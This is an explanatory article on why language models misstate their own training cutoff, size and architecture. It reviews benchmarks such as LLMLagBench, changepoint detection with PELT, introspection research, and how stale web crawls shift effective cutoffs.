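# What language models get wrong about their own training cutoff, size and architecture

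## Where could a language model's knowledge of itself come from?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers have trained further to hold a conversation. People often ask chatbots who made them, how large they are and how recent their information is. The answers are fluent but often wrong. For example, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, asked a range of models for their training cutoff, the date at which a model's training text ends. gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025, gave September 2021. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the date at June 2024, almost three years later.

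The usual term for such an answer is confabulation, a fluent and confident statement made without the knowledge to justify it. The mistake comes from what information the model did and did not receive during training, rather than from a general lack of knowledge. The same model answers 90% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a broad test in the style of school and university exams.

### How a language model works

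A language model answers a question about its own size by the same steps as a question about the capital of France, producing one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its fixed vocabulary, which has 201,088 tokens in gpt-oss-120b. The software around the model draws the next token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. A setting called "temperature" controls the draw. At a low temperature, the software nearly always picks the most likely token, and at a high temperature it picks unlikely tokens more often.

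The network computes the probabilities using a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which it learns in training. A model's size is its number of parameters. The "120b" in gpt-oss-120b stands for 120 billion, rounded from OpenAI's count of 116.8 billion. The architecture is the design of the calculation. gpt-oss-120b has 36 layers that run one after another. It is a "mixture-of-experts" model, in which each layer contains 128 small sub-networks and a routing step picks four of them for each token, so only about 5.1 billion parameters are used for any one token.

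Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the developer runs the network over an enormous amount of text (trillions of tokens for gpt-oss-120b) and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that came next in the text. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not behave like an assistant. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, using example conversations and practice on tasks that have checkable answers. Anthropic describes the same sequence for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and says the model's training data includes public text from the internet and synthetic data that other models generated.

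A model can also get information about itself after training from the system prompt, a passage that the developer or operator places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. OpenAI's published example of a system prompt for the gpt-oss models names OpenAI as the maker and gives the knowledge cutoff as 2024-06. Because this passage is part of the text that the model continues, the model can state its cutoff without having learned it in training.

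### Three kinds of cutoff

The word "cutoff" can refer to three different dates:

- The developer-stated cutoff is the date that the maker publishes as the end of the training data. For gpt-oss-120b it is June 2024.
- The self-reported cutoff is the date that the model gives when someone asks. For gpt-oss-120b it is September 2021.
- The measured cutoff is the date after which the model's performance on dated facts or texts drops. For gpt-oss-120b it is September 2023.

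The developer-stated date is less definite than it looks. Pęzik and colleagues list July 2024 for gpt-oss-120b, but the model card and OpenAI's developer page both give June. Some developers publish two dates for one model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* overview lists both a training data cutoff and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. For the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the reliable date is February 2025, but the training data runs to July 2025, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* The model could defensibly give either month. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) note in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that a stated cutoff may cover only the pretraining data, with later material entering through post-training, and they treat the date as a guideline for users. The release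 date is the firm upper limit, because the weights normally do not change after it.

A model's measured cutoff depends on the test. Pęzik and colleagues asked each model 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven for each week, and chose events that nobody could have predicted in detail. They scored each answer from 0 to 2 and used a statistical procedure to find the dates when the average score shifted. gpt-oss-120b averaged 0.72 before September 2023 and 0.19 after it. Other models had more than one shift. Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024, which may reflect separate phases of training. Developers can also use post-training to make a model decline questions about events after some date. The model will then score badly on those events even if its pretraining text covered them, so Pęzik and colleagues count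 refusals separately.

### The timing problem

Most of the text a model learns from is older than the model. Microsoft uses this to explain, on a help page for customers, why GPT-4 had identified itself as GPT-3. As of August 2023, GPT-4's training data went up to September 2021, and OpenAI released the model in March 2023, so the newest OpenAI model its training text could describe was GPT-3. Microsoft tells customers to expect this behaviour, because the model predicts the next token and has no built-in way to look up which version is running. Microsoft also says it is normal for a model to report a training cutoff that differs from the published one, and directs customers to the published list.

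The same holds for size and architecture. The developer knows the number of layers before pretraining starts, but the web pages in the pretraining data don't contain it because they describe earlier models. Information about a model's name, final parameter count and cutoff reaches the model only if somebody adds it to the training data or the system prompt.

Paleka and colleagues note that the gap between cutoff and release has been getting shorter. It was about eighteen months for GPT-4 and fourteen for gpt-oss-120b. For Claude Fable 5.1, with a June 2026 cutoff and a 1 September 2026 release, it was no more than three months. With a shorter gap, the training text can include descriptions of more closely related models, perhaps even the immediate predecessor. This helps little with the model itself, because its public announcement still comes after the text ends.

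### What "from the weights" means

The important question about a model's self-knowledge is whether its answers depend on facts about that particular model. People often ask instead whether the knowledge comes "from the weights", but when the prompt contains no information about the model, every answer does, including one that repeats a blog post about GPT-3.

One way to make that precise is to imagine changing only the fact in question. Suppose OpenAI had built gpt-oss-120b with 48 layers instead of 36 and trained it on the same text. If the model would still give the same number when asked how many layers it has, then its answer doesn't depend on its layers and would be correct only by coincidence. A correct answer therefore proves little on its own. September 2021 is the wrong cutoff for gpt-oss-120b, but GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, gave the same answer when Pęzik and colleagues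 asked, and that is its published cutoff.

A model's reports about itself can depend on that particular model in more than one way. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models to choose according to randomly set preferences, then asked them in a separate conversation what those preferences were. Because the preferences were random, models could not work them out from common sense, and the guesses of models without the fine-tuning had almost no correlation with the true values (0.10 and −0.01). Accurate reports in this experiment must therefore contain information about the fine-tuned model. But the fine-tuning may have stored a fact about the preferences as well as the preferences themselves. The model would then be recalling that fact, much as it recalls the capital of France, without monitoring how it makes its choices.

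### Four possible sources and how to tell them apart

A model's statement about itself could come from general text about language models, facts the developer supplied, inference from what the model can recall, or privileged access to its own workings. Each source would produce a different pattern of error, so researchers can test for each.

General text is the default source, since every model is trained on a great deal of it. Much of what people write about language models concerns a few famous ones, so answers from this source should tend towards details of those models, such as a cutoff of September 2021 or the name GPT-3. Another sign is that the answers stay the same when the subject of the question changes. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) used this control on predictions of behaviour, such as how often a model gives up a correct answer under pressure. Questions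 about "capable AI agents in general" predicted a model's behaviour about as well as questions about the model itself. The paper did not cover size or cutoffs, but the same control can be used for them. If a model's account of itself is no better than what it, or any other model, would produce about an unnamed assistant, there is no reason to think the account contains anything specific to that model.

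Supplied facts are exact and match the published figure, but those in the system prompt change as soon as somebody edits it. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, GPT-4o normally gave its cutoff as October 2023, which matches OpenAI's documentation, and said there was no public record of a meeting between President Biden and President Xi in 2023. When the system prompt put the cutoff at November 2023, the same model referred to "my last update in November 2023" and gave the date of the meeting, 15 November. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that the model might have guessed that date, because the press was already discussing a possible visit in October. Either way, the weights were the same in both conversations, and the stated cutoff changed with the prompt.

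The test is harder to apply to facts that the developer added in post-training, because an outsider cannot edit them. For those facts, the evidence is a match between the model's answer and the published figure. An exact answer is not enough, because a model can give an exact date, such as September 2021, that is wrong.

A model could infer its cutoff from what it can recall. If it can produce details of events up to the spring of 2023, and almost nothing later, it could reasonably estimate its cutoff as spring 2023. The estimate might be wrong, but it should change with the model's actual knowledge. Later training text should lead to a later answer, and a model with less text from its last few months should give a somewhat early one. gpt-oss-120b does not fit this pattern well, since it can answer some questions about 2022 and 2023 but gives a cutoff before 2022. The inference also requires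 a model that can tell what it knows, which is far from certain. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), GPT-5 answered 76% of questions about 2,226 facts correctly, but when asked whether it knew each fact, it answered yes for only 38%.

Privileged access is a way of knowing about oneself that an outsider with the same evidence lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can recognise in themselves without observing their own behaviour. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) say that a model has privileged access to an internal state only if its way of finding out about that state is more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. In their example, an experimenter takes a sleeping patient's temperature, then wakes the patient and shows them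 the thermometer. The patient can now correctly report a fever, but so could anyone else who saw the thermometer. Similarly, a model that works out its cutoff by answering questions about the news has no privileged access to it, because an outsider can ask the model the same questions and draw the same conclusion.

Song and colleagues applied the test to the temperature setting described above. Four models each wrote a sentence and then judged whether their own temperature was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" when asked for a crazy sentence and "low" when asked for a factual one, whatever the setting was. They were no more accurate about their own sentences than other models were, and no group did better than chance.

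*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence on other quantities as mixed. On the positive side, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict its own behaviour, and it did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) limits its version of the hypothesis to what a model can report "under appropriate elicitation", so one failure with one form of question does not refute that version. An outsider can estimate a training cutoff by asking a long series of dated questions, of which Pęzik and colleagues used 1,713. A model would show privileged access if it gave the right date in a single short answer, provided that nobody had supplied the date and no simple outside guess did as well. gpt-oss-120b gave a date two years earlier than the measured one.

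## How far off are models when asked for their own training cutoff?

gpt-oss-120b is an extreme case of a common error. Pęzik and colleagues asked 35 models for their training cutoff, and for 23 of them they also found a developer-stated date. Seventeen of the 23 gave an earlier date than the developer, six gave the same date and none gave a later one. For 19 of the models, both dates are single and precise to the month. Those models were about 10 months early on average, with a median of 9 months and a maximum of 34.

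These figures are based on the developer's date, which may be wrong. Pęzik and colleagues built their test, LLMLagBench, to measure the cutoff without relying on the developer or the model's own answer. The errors are smaller on average when compared with that measured date, and the models' answers can be too early or too late.

### How LLMLagBench measures a cutoff

Pęzik and colleagues built their 1,713 questions from about 80,000 news items. They grouped the items by topic within each day and had a language model, DeepSeek-V3-0324, draft about 8,400 questions. They then checked the drafts by hand and kept about one in five. They rejected questions that can be answered without the news, such as the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021. They wanted questions such as when the actor Adan Canto died (8 January 2024). All the questions come from eleven British and American outlets, a third of them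 from *The Independent*.

The instructions tell each model to answer briefly, not to speculate, and to write "I don't know" if it doesn't know. DeepSeek-V3-0324 then grades the answer against a reference answer. It gives 2 if the two agree on all the main points, 1 if they partly agree and 0 if they have nothing in common. On a sample of 500 questions, its grades agreed well with those of two human annotators, with Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.81 and 0.83. In a separate pass, the grader flags refusals and evasions.

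Each model's results form a long row of 0s, 1s and 2s in order of date. A model misses some questions from before its cutoff and guesses a few from after it, so no single answer marks the boundary. The task is to find the dates at which the average level shifts, which statisticians call changepoints. Pęzik and colleagues used an algorithm called PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time), which Rebecca Killick and two co-authors published in 2012. In its standard form for shifts in an average, it works like this:

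1. Cut the row into segments at some set of dates, and work out the average score in each segment.
2. Add up the squared differences between each score and the average of its segment. A small sum means that the segments describe the scores well.
3. Add a fixed penalty for every cut. Without a penalty, the best description would put every score in a segment of its own.
4. Choose the set of cuts with the lowest total.

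For m cuts and a penalty β, the total is Σ(score − segment average)² + βm.

Suppose a model scores 2, 2, 1, 2, 0, 0, 1, 0 on eight questions. With no cut, the average is 1 and the squared differences add up to 6. A cut in the middle gives averages of 1.75 and 0.25, and the squared differences fall to 1.5. If each cut adds a penalty of 2, the total is 3.5, which is less than 6, so the cut is worth making. A second cut could reduce the squared differences only to 1.25 and would add another penalty of 2, so the best solution has one cut.

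A row of 1,713 scores has too many possible sets of cuts to try them all. PELT instead works through the row from left to right, storing the lowest total, F(t), for the scores up to each point t. To find F(t), it tries every earlier point s as the last cut and takes the minimum of F(s) + C(s, t) + β, where C(s, t) is the sum of squared differences for the scores between s and t. If F(s) + C(s, t) is at least F(t), a last cut at s can never beat one at t for any later point. PELT then drops s from all later steps, which makes the search fast without changing the result.

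PELT does not require the number of changepoints to be set in advance, which suits models with more than one training phase. However, it returns dates without a margin of error. The number of changepoints it finds also depends on the penalty, and Pęzik and colleagues do not give the value they used.

### The three dates side by side

The table shows twelve of the 35 models, with dates as Pęzik and colleagues list them.

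| Model | Developer-stated | Self-reported | Months too early | Measured changepoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Sep 2021 | Sep 2021 | 0 | Sep 2021, Apr 2022 |
| GPT-4o | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | 0 | Oct 2023 |
| GPT-4o mini | Oct 2023 | Oct 2021 | 24 | Feb 2023, Sep 2023 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Jul 2024 | Sep 2021 | 34 | Sep 2023 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Apr 2024 | Sep 2022 | 19 | Sep 2023, Mar 2024 |
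| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jan 2025 | Apr 2024 | 9 | Feb 2023, Dec 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jan 2025 | Jul 2024 | 6 | Mar 2024, Jun 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Aug 2024 | Nov 2023 | 9 | Feb 2023, May 2024 |
| Grok-4 | Nov 2024 | Oct 2023 | 13 | Nov 2024, Jan 2025 |
| Kimi K2 | Jul 2025 | Apr 2025 | 3 | Feb 2023, Jan 2025 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Dec 2023 | Dec 2023 | 0 | Feb 2023, Sep 2023 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | none | Nov 2024 | – | Feb 2023, Jul 2024 |

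OpenAI gives the training cutoff of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b as June 2024, not July. This correction reduces both models' errors to 33 months and leaves the average at 10 months. The July 2025 date for Kimi K2 comes from Simtheory, a third-party site, rather than from the model's developer, Moonshot AI.

Grok-4, from xAI, has one of the clearest boundaries. Its scores averaged 1.67 until 18 November 2024, then fell in two steps, the second on 1 January 2025. Its refusal rate rose from 6.5% to 77.0%. The stated cutoff is November 2024, which matches the test. When asked, the model gave October 2023 according to the paper's table and November 2023 according to its text, at least a year too early in either case. On the online leaderboard that Pęzik and colleagues maintain, its average score was between 1.49 and 1.71 in every month from November 2023 to October 2024, about the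 same as in the months before. If Grok-4 had worked out its cutoff from the news it could recall, it should have given a later date.

Claude Sonnet 4's results are less regular. It declined 28.7% of the questions from before February 2023, 46.8% of those from February 2023 to December 2024, and 95.1% of those after that. The December 2024 changepoint is a month before Anthropic's stated date, but the model gave its cutoff as April 2024, eight months before the changepoint. April 2024 is also the month with its lowest average score (0.54) before the final drop. From July to November 2024, its averages were back between 0.91 and 1.21. If the model's answer was based on what it could recall, such a dip might well explain it, but with 35 models in the test, one such match could easily be chance.

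No such explanation is available for gpt-oss-120b. Its stated cutoff is September 2021, yet it averaged 0.79 on questions about events in 2022, slightly better than its 0.75 on questions about 2021. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have trained the model to be very conservative about what it claims to know, but its refusals don't support this. A model trained to disclaim knowledge of everything after September 2021 should decline questions about 2022, but gpt-oss-120b declined only 5.9% of questions about events before September 2023. Even on later events, it declined only 32.2% and mostly gave wrong answers instead.

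### Self-reports that are too late

Of the 34 models with at least one changepoint, 20 gave a date before their last changepoint, four gave the same month and nine gave a later date. The remaining model, Mixtral 8x22B, gave only "2023". Among the 30 models that gave a month, the stated date was on average about six months before the measured date and ten months before the developer's date.

The nine late answers have different explanations. Kimi K2's stated cutoff was April 2025, three months after its last changepoint, but its scores fall gradually. It averaged 0.74 on questions from January 2025, 0.38 on February's, 0.25 on March's and 0.11 on April's, so April is a reasonable description of where its knowledge ends. Mistral Medium 3.1's stated cutoff was November 2024, four months after its last changepoint. It scored zero on every question from October, November and December 2024, so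 the test gives no evidence that its knowledge extends to November.

Meta's Llama models all give exactly the cutoff date that Meta publishes. Both the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 give December 2023, although the small model's measured knowledge ends in March 2023 and the large one's in September 2023. If each model had estimated the date from its own recall, the small one should have given an earlier month. Their identical, exact answers suggest that the date was supplied to them.

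Other comparisons between related models show how loosely the answer is tied to the measured date:

- Mistral Medium 3 and Mistral Medium 3.1 have the same two changepoints, but Medium 3 said December 2023 and Medium 3.1 said November 2024.
- Three DeepSeek models have their last changepoint in July 2024. DeepSeek-R1-0528 gave that month, DeepSeek-V3-0324 said September 2023 and DeepSeek-V3.1 said October 2023.
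- GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini have the same stated cutoff, and their last changepoints are about five weeks apart. GPT-4o named the right month and GPT-4o mini was two years out.

In each case the cutoff stayed almost the same while the answer moved by nine months or more, so something other than the cutoff must have changed the answer. Across all 30 models, however, those with newer knowledge tend to give later dates. The correlation between the self-reported and measured dates is about 0.67, where 1 would mean that they rise together perfectly. This is weak evidence that models can detect where their knowledge ends, because newer models were also trained on newer text about language models, and their developers may have given them the date.

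### How reliable is the measured date?

Eighteen of the 34 models, from ten developers, have a changepoint in January or February 2023. Separate training phases are unlikely to explain this, because all ten developers would have had to end a phase in the same two months.

Harder questions probably explain part of the pattern. On the leaderboard, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 1.46 on questions from February 2023, 0.68 on those from March and 1.36 on those from May. A training cutoff would not cause a dip followed by a recovery. Claude Opus 4.5, with a stated cutoff in 2025, also dropped in March 2023, from 1.71 to 1.11. Difficulty can't explain everything, because Gemini 3 Pro shows almost no dip and some models never recover from theirs. But because difficulty can cause an early drop, the last changepoint, after which most models score close to zero, is a better estimate of the cutoff than the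 first. The measured cutoffs of models whose only changepoint is in early 2023 are also doubtful. Ministral 8B, for example, gave its cutoff as October 2023, which appears to be nine months too late, but the measured date may be too early.

*FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) deals with this problem by giving the same questions to control models. It has 9,000 multiple-choice questions about financial facts, 200 for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. The controls were four older Qwen2.5 models, which came out before the events in question and so could only guess. Between the first four and last four months of a 13-month window, accuracy fell by 50.2 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and by 3.9 for the controls. Nearly all of GPT-6 Astra's drop must therefore come from a lack of knowledge. LLMLagBench has no comparable control.

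Li and colleagues also estimated how precise their dates are by repeating the whole procedure 1,000 times on random resamples of the questions. For GPT-6 Astra, 97.4% of the repeats gave the same month. For Claude Haiku 4.5, only 45.7% did, and the middle 90% of the dates ran from July 2024 to April 2025. LLMLagBench gives no such range, but its dates have moved a little between the paper and the leaderboard. The boundary moved from July to September 2023 for gpt-oss-20b, and from September to August 2023 for gpt-oss-120b.

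Model size also affects the result. Google gives August 2024 as the cutoff for both Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 3 4B, but the larger model's last changepoint is in May 2024 and the smaller one's only changepoint is in January. Gemma 3 4B averaged only 0.36 before that changepoint, so the test detected little knowledge even then. For a small model, the measured date is when the test stops detecting any knowledge, and the training text may continue for months after it.

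The grading adds some noise. Pęzik and colleagues give the example of a question about when George Foreman died, which was in March 2025. A model that replies that he is still alive might get a high mark, because the reply is reasonable given what the model has read. They examined one model's answers to 252 questions from after its cutoff and found that 20 had received full marks. PELT still found the boundary, because a few lucky answers hardly change the average of a long segment.

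### How reliable is the developer's date?

A stated cutoff is only a guideline, so Paleka and colleagues advise researchers to leave a gap of a few months after the cutoff when testing a model on events it can't know about. Some developers, including Mistral, publish no cutoff date, and LLMLagBench has no developer's date for 12 of its 35 models.

The measured cutoff, taken as the last changepoint, is earlier than the developer's stated cutoff for 17 of the 23 models that have both, in the same month for three and later for three. Cohere's documentation gives July 2024 for Command R+, and the model said January 2023, so its answer counts as 18 months too early. But its last changepoint is on 15 January 2023, which suggests that the model's answer was right and that the published date is a poor guide to what it knows.

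In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) found the same tendency with a different method. Jia named a month and asked each of 15 models 20 times which way an economic outcome had gone that month. The cutoff was the last month for which a model showed more than a minimal tendency to recall an outcome. These cutoffs were up to eight months earlier than the developers' dates. The two methods disagree on Llama 3.1 70B, however. In Jia's test, its recall ended at Meta's stated date of December 2023, three months later than in LLMLagBench.

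The dates can also differ in the other direction. Li and colleagues compared stated and measured cutoffs for five recent models:

| Model | Developer-stated | Measured | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 | 2 months later |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 | 4 months later |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | none |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | none |
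| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | none |

OpenAI seems to state its cutoff dates cautiously. It discloses that it collected some of GPT-6 Astra's training data as late as August 2026, more than three months after the stated cutoff. The four-month difference for GPT-5.6 Sol is less certain than it looks, because only a third of the resampled estimates fell in June and many were as early as March.

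The measured dates in this table mean something slightly different from those in LLMLagBench. Li and colleagues fit a curve with a high level, a steady decline and a low level, and take the first month at the low level as the cutoff. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the decline starts in October 2025 and ends in June 2026. The end also varies by subject, falling in March 2026 for questions about market movements and in August for questions about economic policy. No single month describes such a model's cutoff exactly, so a self-report anywhere in that range would be hard to call wrong.

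Disagreements of this kind could explain a self-reported cutoff that is a few months off, but not the largest errors. GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-3, Grok-4 and the two gpt-oss models all gave dates at least a year earlier than both the developer's date and the measured one.

### How the question was asked, and newer models

The self-reports are the least documented part of LLMLagBench. Pęzik and colleagues give the full prompt for the news questions but not the wording of the question about the cutoff. They also don't say how many times they asked it or whether the models had a system prompt. Some answers appear unstable or imprecise. The entry for Gemini 2.0 Flash has two answers, September 2021 and 2023, and Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Haiku named only a year, 2021. A system prompt containing the cutoff date could turn a large error into an exact match, so the figures may depend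 on test conditions that the paper doesn't report.

The same model can give different dates when asked repeatedly. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, asked Claude models for their training cutoff through Anthropic's ordinary chat interface every day for 30 days, from 13 September to 12 October 2026. Claude Sonnet 5's answer was January 2026 on 23 days, the end of August 2026 on six, and both at different times on the remaining day. Anyone who asked only once could have recorded either date, seven months apart.

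This variation may not have been random, because on the six August days Sonnet 5 also wrote comments about 16% longer than usual on an unrelated task. Vasilyev suspects that Anthropic was running a different model or configuration under the same name. A consistent answer doesn't prove that the system stayed the same, either. Claude Opus 5 gave the end of May 2026 every day, including five days on which its political judgments became much more neutral for no known reason. Because the chat interface has a system prompt that the user doesn't control, the experiment can't show whether any of these dates came from the models' training.

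Almost no data combines all three dates for recent models. The version of the leaderboard with questions up to October 2025 includes GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large 2512, but Pęzik and colleagues left the self-reported cutoff blank for all four. GPT-5 would be a useful case because its other two dates are close. Its stated cutoff is September 2024, which *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* also uses, and its last changepoint is in October 2024. That version of the leaderboard has no models released in 2026. Vasilyev has self-reports from 2026 models but no measured dates for them. Li and colleagues have measured dates, but they don't include self-reports and tested none of the same models as Vasilyev.

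## Why do models usually place their cutoff too early?

In the test by Pęzik and colleagues, all 17 models that disagreed with their developer's date gave an earlier one, so something biases the answers towards earlier dates. If early and late errors were equally likely and the models were independent, all 17 errors would be early only about once in 130,000 tries, though related models are not independent.

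A model that infers its cutoff from what it can recall may guess too early for two reasons. People go on writing about an event for years, so its training data may cover the last months before the cutoff thinly. The training text may also be older than the date on which the developer collected it. Alternatively, the model may repeat the cutoff of an older assistant instead of inferring its own.

### Thin coverage of the last months

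An invented example shows how thin coverage of recent events could lead a model to place its cutoff too early. Suppose that t months after an event, people have written a share 1 − exp(−t/12) of everything they will ever write about it. Training data that end one month after the event then contain 8% of its final coverage, rising to 39% after 6 months, 63% after 12 and 86% after 24. If the model places its cutoff where coverage falls to half, it is about eight months early, because 1 − exp(−t/12) = 1/2 when t = 12 × ln 2, or about 8.3.

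The formula's result matches the median error of nine months against the developers' dates, but this isn't evidence for the explanation, because the 12 in the formula is made up. For a time constant τ and threshold share f, the error is −τ × ln(1 − f) months, so suitable values can produce any error. Testing the explanation requires measuring how fast coverage grows.

News coverage grows much faster than in the example. *Postmortem memory of public figures in news and social media* (West, Leskovec and Potts, 2021) counted daily mentions of 2,362 public figures in English-language online news for a year before and after their deaths. Mentions jumped at death, fell steeply for about 30 days and then levelled off near their earlier rate. The best-fitting curve was a × t^(−1.34) + c, where t is the number of days since the death and c is a constant background. By this fit, about half of the first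 year's extra mentions come within three days and more than 80% within 30 days. Only 7% of the people had a large and lasting rise in coverage.

Lugos and Gruppi (2026) found a similar pattern for other events in *Tracking the Temporal Dynamics of News Coverage of Catastrophic and Violent Events*. Across 126,602 news articles, coverage surged rapidly and then declined gradually. Most Wikipedia event pages also appear soon after the first news report, according to *Approaches for Enriching and Improving Textual Knowledge Bases* (2018). If news and Wikipedia were the only sources that mattered, only the last few weeks before the cutoff would be thinly covered.

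Specialist knowledge may build up more slowly. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested models on 721 questions about clinical guidelines that had changed. Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as the guidelines got newer, with no sharp drop at the cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that older guidelines have more citations and so appear more often in training text, but they did not count the citations. The decline also spans many years of guidelines, so it is weak evidence about the last few months before the cutoff.

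The gap between Anthropic's two published cutoffs gives a rough idea of how long the thin period lasts. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic puts the reliable knowledge cutoff at January 2025, six months before the training data ends. In a later table in Anthropic's *Models overview*, the gaps for three models are zero, five and five months. Thin coverage could plausibly lead a model to place its cutoff about half a year too early. It can't explain Grok-4's answer, which was a year early even though the model's recall stayed level almost to its stated cutoff.

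The end of the training data may also be hard to locate because writing changes gradually. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports that topics, style and document length drift from year to year in three large collections of web text. Models perform steadily worse as the test text gets further in time from the training text, and the loss is greater for later text than for earlier text. This gradual change doesn't by itself explain why models place their cutoff too early rather than too late.

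### Dated Data and the effective cutoff

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) is the main source of the idea that a model's data can be older than their official date. It defines a model's "effective cutoff" for a source, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version of that source that matches the model best. One model can have different effective cutoffs for different sources. Cheng and colleagues measured how well each model predicted dated versions of the same documents, rather than asking the models for their cutoffs.

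Their measure was perplexity. To compute it, a researcher runs the model over an existing text and records the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ).

Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to the tokens in a text. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Text that closely resembles the training data tends to have low perplexity.

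Cheng and colleagues downloaded a version of each of the 5,000 most edited Wikipedia pages for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They computed the perplexity of the first 512 tokens of each version, dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of values in each month, and averaged the rest. The month with the lowest average is the effective cutoff. Because the pages are the same in every month, differences between months reflect edits rather than a change of subject. The low point is often broad, so Cheng and colleagues advise reading the result as a range of dates.

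The same test on *New York Times* articles used 500 different ones for each month from January 2016 to July 2020. Perplexity began to rise in early 2020 for the models whose web data ended that year. For news, which publishers rarely rewrite, the effective cutoff matched the official one.

The results for Wikipedia were different. The table includes five of the models that Cheng and colleagues tested and three newer ones that van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues tested with the same method in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026). The dates come from the 2026 paper.

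| Model | End of training data | Lowest perplexity on Wikipedia | Months earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | Sep 2020 | Mar 2020 | 6 |
| GPT-J 6B | Sep 2020 | Mar 2020 | 6 |
| Falcon-RW 7B | Jan/Feb 2023 | Jan 2020 | 36–37 |
| OLMo 7B | Feb/Mar 2023 | Feb/Mar 2020 | 36 |
| RedPajama 7B | Jun 2023 | Jun 2019 | 48 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Dec 2023 | Nov 2020 | 37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Dec 2023 | May 2019 | 55 |
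| OLMo 2 7B | Dec 2023 | Sep 2018 | 63 |

Some of the end dates are uncertain. Cheng and colleagues put the last web data at January 2023 for RedPajama and June 2023 for OLMo, which would make the gaps 43 and about 40 months. Both gaps are at least three years with either set of dates.

The cutoffs estimated for Pythia and GPT-J are nearly correct because both models learned from the Pile, a public dataset whose makers deliberately included a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. Model size made little difference. Within each family, perplexity was lowest at the same date for Pythia models from under a billion to 12 billion parameters and for LLaMA models from 7 to 65 billion.

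### Old pages and surviving copies

Cheng and colleagues could look for the cause because the training data of these models were public or well described. They indexed nearly four trillion tokens and searched them for copies of the Wikipedia pages. They counted a document as a copy if changing at most 20% of its characters would turn it into one of the dated versions of a page, and assigned it to the month of the closest version.

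Much of the old text came from new web crawls. A crawl is a collection of pages that a program downloads by following links, and most developers start with crawls from Common Crawl, a public archive. A crawl from 2023 contains many pages that nobody has changed for years, including copies of old Wikipedia articles on other websites. RedPajama's training data included a full copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but more than 80% of its Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023. Falcon-RW's dataset excluded wikipedia.org but still contained copies of its articles from other sites.

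*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) estimates the age of a million pages in C4, a dataset made from a single crawl in April 2019. It dates each page by when the Internet Archive first recorded its address. About 92% dated from 2011 to 2019, and some of the others were 10 to 20 years older than the crawl. The estimate is rough because the Internet Archive had recorded only about 65% of the addresses, sometimes months late.

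The other cause was a failure to remove duplicates. Developers try to delete repeated text, but their software often misses copies with small differences. Falcon-RW's dataset has two versions of the article on the Qing dynasty that contain the same passage with different footnote numbers. C4 has two copies of the article on Natalie Portman that differ only in their spacing. RedPajama's web data contain ten identical copies of the article on Adam Sandler.

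Removing duplicates can also make the problem worse. Pythia includes a second set of models trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile, without the extra copies of the March 2020 Wikipedia. Those models lost the sharp low point at March 2020, and their effective cutoff moved earlier, towards the old copies from the web.

Old pages and missed duplicates could leave recent events with thinner coverage even if nobody wrote anything new about past events. RedPajama's data come from five crawls between 2019 and 2023. A page that has been online since 2018 can appear in all five, whereas a page from December 2022 can appear only in the last. Unless the developer removes duplicates, the data end up with more copies of pages about older events. This is a more likely cause of the slow growth in coverage than the news cycle, although Cheng and colleagues didn't measure it for individual events.

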